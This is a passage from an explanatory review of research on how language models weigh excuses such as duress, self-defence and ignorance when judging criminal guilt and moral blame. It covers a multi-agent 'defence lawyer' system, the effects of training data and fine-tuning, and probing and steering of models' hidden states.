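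It is less clear that the lawyer caused the improvement. Qwen did equally well, with a difference of 52 points, when several copies of the model debated each case and none was assigned to defend anyone. Debate convicted more innocent defendants (43%) than the lawyer method did, but acquitted far fewer guilty ones (5%). It did worse than the lawyer method with the other two models.

Jeong and Lee also took the system apart, using Qwen and two sets of Chinese cases with rewritten convictions, called CAIL and ELAM.

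| Version of the system | CAIL: innocent judged guilty | CAIL: guilty judged guilty | ELAM: innocent judged guilty | ELAM: guilty judged guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.7% | 66.1% | 23.2% | 78.4% |
| Without the lawyer | 27.9% | 62.9% | 38.8% | 98.0% |
| Generic critic instead of the lawyer | 55.7% | 94.3% | 56.4% | 98.0% |

On the CAIL cases, the lawyer improved the model's judgment, widening the difference between guilty and innocent defendants from 35 points to 55. On the ELAM cases, the lawyer slightly narrowed the difference, from 59 points to 55, so it mostly replaced wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee accept this for the ELAM result. They say the lawyer makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper" by acting as a counterweight that shifts the point at which the model convicts.

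Two of their other experiments show how easily a defence lawyer can make a model more lenient without helping it distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones. Without the division into three stages, the model convicted innocent defendants about as often as guilty ones. When they added the lawyer to a model that other researchers had trained to recognise acquittals, it acquitted more than 98% of the guilty defendants in both sets.

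The lawyer's tone also affects the verdicts. Qwen's false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 58.84% with a softer lawyer and 16.69% with the standard one. Jeong and Lee present this as a useful control that lets users choose how much to favour the defendant. It also means that the size of the improvement depends on how forceful the lawyer's instructions are, even though the facts about the defendant stay the same.

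### Whether the excuse did the work

The lawyer helped defendants with an excuse or justification about as much as those whose offence was never established, which suggests that it did not mainly teach the model to value excuses. Qwen's false guilty rate fell by roughly four-fifths in each group, to 17.08% where the offence was not established, 17.40% where the act was justified and 12.83% where the defendant was not culpable.

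Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 convicted defendants, 370 of them at the first stage, before the lawyer could raise self-defence or duress. In about 68% of those 370 cases, it reasoned that the conduct was a crime but answered that it was not. The same error would produce a correct acquittal if the defendant were innocent, so some of the correct acquittals may also be accidental. Errors that affect both groups equally can't explain a 52-point difference between them, but they do inflate the fall in the false guilty rate.

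In some wrongful acquittals, the model does seem to have given an excuse too much weight. Assault and injury cases make up 42% of the wrongful acquittals, and Jeong and Lee say that the model typically believed a claim of self-defence when both people had been fighting. How common this was is unclear, because only 21 of the 404 defendants were acquitted at the stage that covers self-defence.

Poor arguments were probably not the problem. Police investigators rated the lawyer's arguments in 50 cases at 4.42 out of 5 on average, against 2.87 for those from the debate method. They gave the highest marks to arguments that the act was justified. But an advocate can argue well for an excuse that deserves little weight, so a judge who is sensitive to excuses has to resist some good arguments. A matched pair of cases would test this. The model could judge the case of the man with the knife with and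 without his continuing threats to kill, keeping the lawyer and the ten minutes of pressure on his neck in both versions. If the lawyer won an acquittal both times, the threats would not be what persuaded the judge.

The two commercial models improved less on the Korean cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false guilty rate fell from 76.75% to 61.95%, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 59.71% to 58.46%. Both improved more on the rewritten CAIL cases, where GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 40.36% to 21.43%. Perhaps a lawyer helps these models most when the story already states the excuse plainly. Jeong and Lee don't report a wrongful acquittal rate for either model, so even the larger falls could be partly or wholly due to leniency.

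## Why models might weigh excuses differently: training data and internal representations

Models were far more lenient than people about ignorance, yet GPT-4o ignored a general's remorse, and several small models convicted most of the acquitted Korean defendants. An overall tendency towards harshness can't explain these results. Researchers have proposed causes at different stages of a model's development. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. The documents, the labels people supply and the fine-tuning could each affect how much an excuse counts. Other researchers have looked inside finished models to see whether they represent excuses at all.

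### The official story of judging

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o ignored sympathy because it had learned the official account of how judges work, in which the law consists of clear rules and judges have little discretion in applying them. Most judges describe their work this way and most non-experts believe them, so this account probably dominates the text that models learn from. Posner and Saran think it outweighs the realist view held by many scholars.

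The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, so a model trained on such reasons would learn the law from them but not the judges' sympathy. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that fine-tuning GPT-4o on published opinions would have made it respond to sympathy.

If they are right, models should neglect only the circumstances that judges leave out of their opinions. Judges write openly about duress, self-defence and, at sentencing, remorse, so a model that follows their stated reasoning should give these their full legal weight. The war crimes appeal can't test this because, apart from the precedent, the experimenters varied only how sympathetic the defendant was, which they regarded as legally irrelevant.

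The explanation also implies that a model should become less indifferent to the defendant's character when it isn't playing a judge, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o responded to the defendant's character when it played a legal scholar, though apparently in the wrong direction, and didn't respond to it when it played an experimental subject. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant even when playing a judge, though it presumably learned from similar text.

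Posner and Saran add that their conclusion would not apply to models that developers have fine-tuned or trained on human feedback. They presumably mean extra training for judicial work, since ordinary chat models have already had both. GPT-4o's formalism could therefore come from fine-tuning and human feedback rather than from the text it was first trained on.

### Facts written from the prosecution's side

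Jeong and Lee argue that models trained on criminal judgments learn to accept the prosecution's account as the truth. The statement of facts in a judgment usually follows that account, and most cases in the standard datasets end in conviction.

A model may have learned from thousands of judgments that defendants are usually guilty, or it may have learned no such pattern and be relying on the one-sided account in its prompt. In the second case, a neutral retelling of the same facts should produce more acquittals without retraining.

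One of their own results counts against a fixed presumption of guilt. When they asked Qwen-2.5-7B directly for verdicts on the rewritten Chinese cases, it convicted only 30% of the innocent defendants and 30% of the guilty ones. When they told it to extract who had acted, on whom, how and in what state of mind, it convicted 56% of the innocent and 78% of the guilty. The model's training was the same both times, so how they put the question must account for much of the harshness.

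Changing the training data has not solved the problem either. Other researchers fine-tuned a model on convictions rewritten as acquittals, but it still convicted 83% of the acquitted Korean defendants, about as many as Qwen did without that training. Jeong and Lee think the model learned to spot artificial signs of innocence in the rewritten cases. But it was also trained on Chinese cases and tested on Korean ones, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of training text.

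In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, retelling a dispute from another point of view changed many verdicts, which is consistent with the idea that models simply believe a one-sided account. But most of the unstable verdicts were in borderline cases, so a one-sided account may matter less when an excuse is clearly good or clearly bad.

Individual words may also affect how a model weighs an excuse. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that when everyday situations contained expressions such as "must" and "ought to", GPT-4o judged the obligation to be stronger than people did. A case file full of statements about what the defendant was obliged to do might therefore lead a model to give an excuse less weight. To test this, researchers could give a model two versions of the file that state the same duties in different words.

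### Labels that leave out the excuse

Before chatbots, developers often built automated judges by having people label thousands of examples and training a model to copy the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed that such a model can be harsher than the people who labelled its data.

The researchers invented four rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features. For the meals, one group of participants looked at photographs without seeing the rule and marked whether each feature, such as a high sugar content, was present. If they marked any feature as present, the researchers counted the meal as a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the meal broke it.

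The two methods should logically give the same answer, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 banned features, people who judged the rule were also less likely to report that the feature was present. Telling the other group what the labels were for did not remove the difference.

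Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Wrongly saying that someone broke a rule is unfair to them, not just inaccurate, as it would be to call a meal sugary when it isn't.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. The classifiers trained on the factual labels wrongly reported violations more often in all four settings. The loss of accuracy was as large as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the labels or thrown away at least half of the data.

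Factual labels could also remove excuses. If a labeller is asked only whether Anna passed on a customer's details, the answer is yes, and a program that treats every yes as a violation leaves out the threat to her son. Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately excluded features that depended on a person's intentions, so their experiment did not test this. Their result concerns borderline facts, and is evidence more about baseline severity than about how much an excuse reduces blame.

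The result also comes from an older kind of system, a text classifier called ALBERT that is tiny by current standards. ALBERT learned its verdicts directly from the labels, while a chat model learns from a vast amount of text and from ratings of whole answers. A search found no repeat of the experiment on large language models.

This explanation would fit the finding in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) that language models expect and endorse more punishment and confrontation over broken social norms than people do. But the study did not trace this to labels. In the kidney vignettes, by contrast, models assigned less fault than people did, even to patients who knew the risk.

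### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is easier to study than training text because some developers release versions of their models from both before and after fine-tuning. Raimondi and colleagues tested both versions on their stories about side effects that an agent foresaw but did not care about. The table shows how much more intentional the models rated harmful side effects than helpful ones, on a scale from 0 to 10.

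| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same stories, and the gap in their ratings was 3.15. Fine-tuning therefore moved Llama and Mistral about halfway to the human gap and both Gemma models past it. If judgments of intention carry over to blame, "I wasn't trying to hurt anyone" would reduce blame less with the fine-tuned versions than with the originals.

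The comparison is imperfect because a model that has only been pretrained continues text and has not learned to answer questions. Before fine-tuning, all the ratings for both harmful and helpful side effects fell between about 3.5 and 5.6, roughly what guessing would produce. These models may have learned the human asymmetry from their training data without being able to express it as a number. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) explains that the only prompt format the pretrained and fine-tuned versions share is plain text to be completed, which can misrepresent how a chat model behaves. Raimondi and colleagues themselves think fine-tuning may amplify an asymmetry that was already there.

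A better design would separate the effects of pretraining from those of the fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases by fine-tuning different pretrained models on each other's instruction data. A bias should stay with the model if it comes from pretraining and move with the data if it comes from fine-tuning. The study concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. The same design with matched pairs could show where a model's tendency to assign less blame for duress or ignorance comes from.

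The usual training for chatbots seems to produce biases in moral decisions that other fine-tuning can avoid. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version strongly preferred inaction in moral dilemmas, and its decisions depended on whether the question was worded so that "yes" or "no" meant acting. PsyPost reports that neither bias appeared in the pretrained version or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

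Cheung and colleagues found that most of the chat models they tested were biased towards answering "no". This could distort studies of excuses. A model with this bias will seem strict when the question is "Was it acceptable for Hank to damage the property?" and lenient when the question is "Is Hank to blame?", regardless of how it weighs the threat to his son. Researchers could detect the bias by asking both questions about both versions of a story.

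### Where the asymmetry sits

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find the part of the model that fine-tuning had changed. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it in a series of layers. The researchers ran the same story through the original and fine-tuned versions of a model, copied the hidden states at one layer from the original into the fine-tuned version, and let the fine-tuned version finish. They repeated this for every layer.

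At the best layer, the gap between harmful and helpful side effects disappeared in Llama and Mistral and fell to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle and later layers.

The experiment shows that the asymmetry depends on what fine-tuning did to the earlier part of the model's calculation, but the claim that one layer holds it seems too strong. The hidden states at a layer contain the results of all the layers before it, so copying them from the original model into the fine-tuned version discards everything the fine-tuned version had worked out up to that point. The patched model is in effect the original up to that layer and the fine-tuned version after it. On a test of truthfulness, patched Mistral scored 46%, closer to the original's 43% than to the fine-tuned version's 56%, which fits this description.

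### Reading an excuse from hidden states

Yu and colleagues looked for the five facts in their benchmark (intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation) in the hidden states of five small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. To detect voluntariness, for example, a probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

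probability that the agent acted freely = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers choose w and b using stories in which they know whether the agent acted freely, then test the probe on other stories. The probe has to be simple because, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a more complex classifier might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model.

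Yu and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model wrote its verdict. For the vignettes, they trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on an eighth, so a probe could not succeed by memorising details specific to one type, such as drowning. Random guessing would score 50%.

Probes detected intention and obligation most reliably, with scores close to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models, and the scores for voluntariness and controllability varied more from model to model. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near 50%, as expected if the other probes were detecting a real signal.

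The information was present before the models began to reason. Probes on the last word of the prompt averaged 73.8%, compared with 71.1% for probes just before the verdict. So writing out the reasoning steps did not generally make the facts easier for probes to detect, although it did for voluntariness, foreknowledge and controllability in Qwen3-8B.

The high score for obligation may be partly an artefact. In the vignettes, an agent's role determines both obligation and voluntariness. Supervisors and parents, for example, have a duty to prevent harm. A probe could score well by detecting that somebody is a supervisor, even if the model has no separate representation of duty. Testing on new types of event does not fully prevent this, because supervisors appear in several types. The score for intention is less likely to have this problem, because intention varies independently of role in most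 of the templates.

### Steering a judgment

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To check, Yu and colleagues changed the hidden states and watched the verdicts, a method called steering. The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, along which the evidence for a fact grows stronger. The researchers removed whatever that direction shared with the probes for the other four facts, then added it to the hidden state or subtracted it:

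new hidden state = old hidden state ± α × direction

The constant α sets the size of the change. If a model is about to rate Anna's blame as "medium", adding the voluntariness direction should raise the rating, as if she had acted more freely, and subtracting the direction should lower it.

In this test, a "medium" or "low" rating had to move the right way in both directions, and an unchanged rating counted as a failure. To pass, a direction had to succeed on significantly more than half of the questions, both on its own and when compared with a random direction and with one from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

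Steering worked best about 60% of the way through each model's layers, where 33 of the 50 combinations of model, fact and type of judgment passed. Intention and obligation passed in all five models for both responsibility and blame, which accounts for 20 of the 33. The other three facts passed in 13 of their 30 combinations.

Voluntariness passed in every model, but only at some layers. Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability had the fewest effects, and they appeared at isolated layers. On this evidence, these models' verdicts are more reliably connected to accident and lack of duty than to coercion, ignorance and incapacity. The limited effect of controllability resembles the result of the game-show experiment, in which older OpenAI models did not excuse contestants for being weak.

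A direction can also change a verdict because it represents something other than the concept it is named for. The "intention" direction might partly represent how bad the agent seems, which would also raise blame. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they removed only the overlap with their other four probes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In tests on 14 models, the components identified as moral carried only about a fifth more of the effect for normative statements than for descriptive statements about a person.

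### From five small models to larger ones

A model can judge blame poorly even when its internal representations can be read and steered. Llama 3.2 1B passed the steering tests for intention and obligation, yet its ranking of agents by blame was almost unrelated to the experts' (a correlation of 0.009). Steering tests show that shifting a model's representations along a direction changes its verdict, but they don't show that an excuse in the story shifts them by the right amount.

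The order of the five facts may not hold in larger models either. Foreknowledge was one of the less consistent facts here, but much stronger models gave it great weight in the kidney study. Yu and colleagues warn against generalising from their five models, which differ in family and training as well as size. A model that fails the test for a fact may still use that fact. Larger models may also spread the same information over more of the network, where a simple probe or a single edit would miss some of it. Outside researchers usually can't run these tests on commercial models, because companies don't give access to the hidden states.

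Sauter and Schirmer steered something closer to the weight a model gives a circumstance. They found a direction that could reliably increase or decrease how far a model's choice shifts when a dilemma gains extra context, such as a family tie to the victim, at least in open models, where such edits are possible. This sensitivity to context is also distinct from general agreement with people. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the human majority on only 35% of the original dilemmas, compared with 60% for DeepSeek-V3, but its shifts tracked people's better for two of the three kinds of context.

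Combining probes with matched pairs would help explain why a model doesn't reduce blame when there is an excuse. Researchers could give the model both versions of Anna's story and compare the voluntariness probe's readings. If the reading hardly changed when the thief threatened her son, the model probably would not have represented the coercion. If the reading fell sharply but the blame rating stayed the same, the model would have represented the threat but given it little weight, and a prompt that only pointed out the threat would be unlikely to help.
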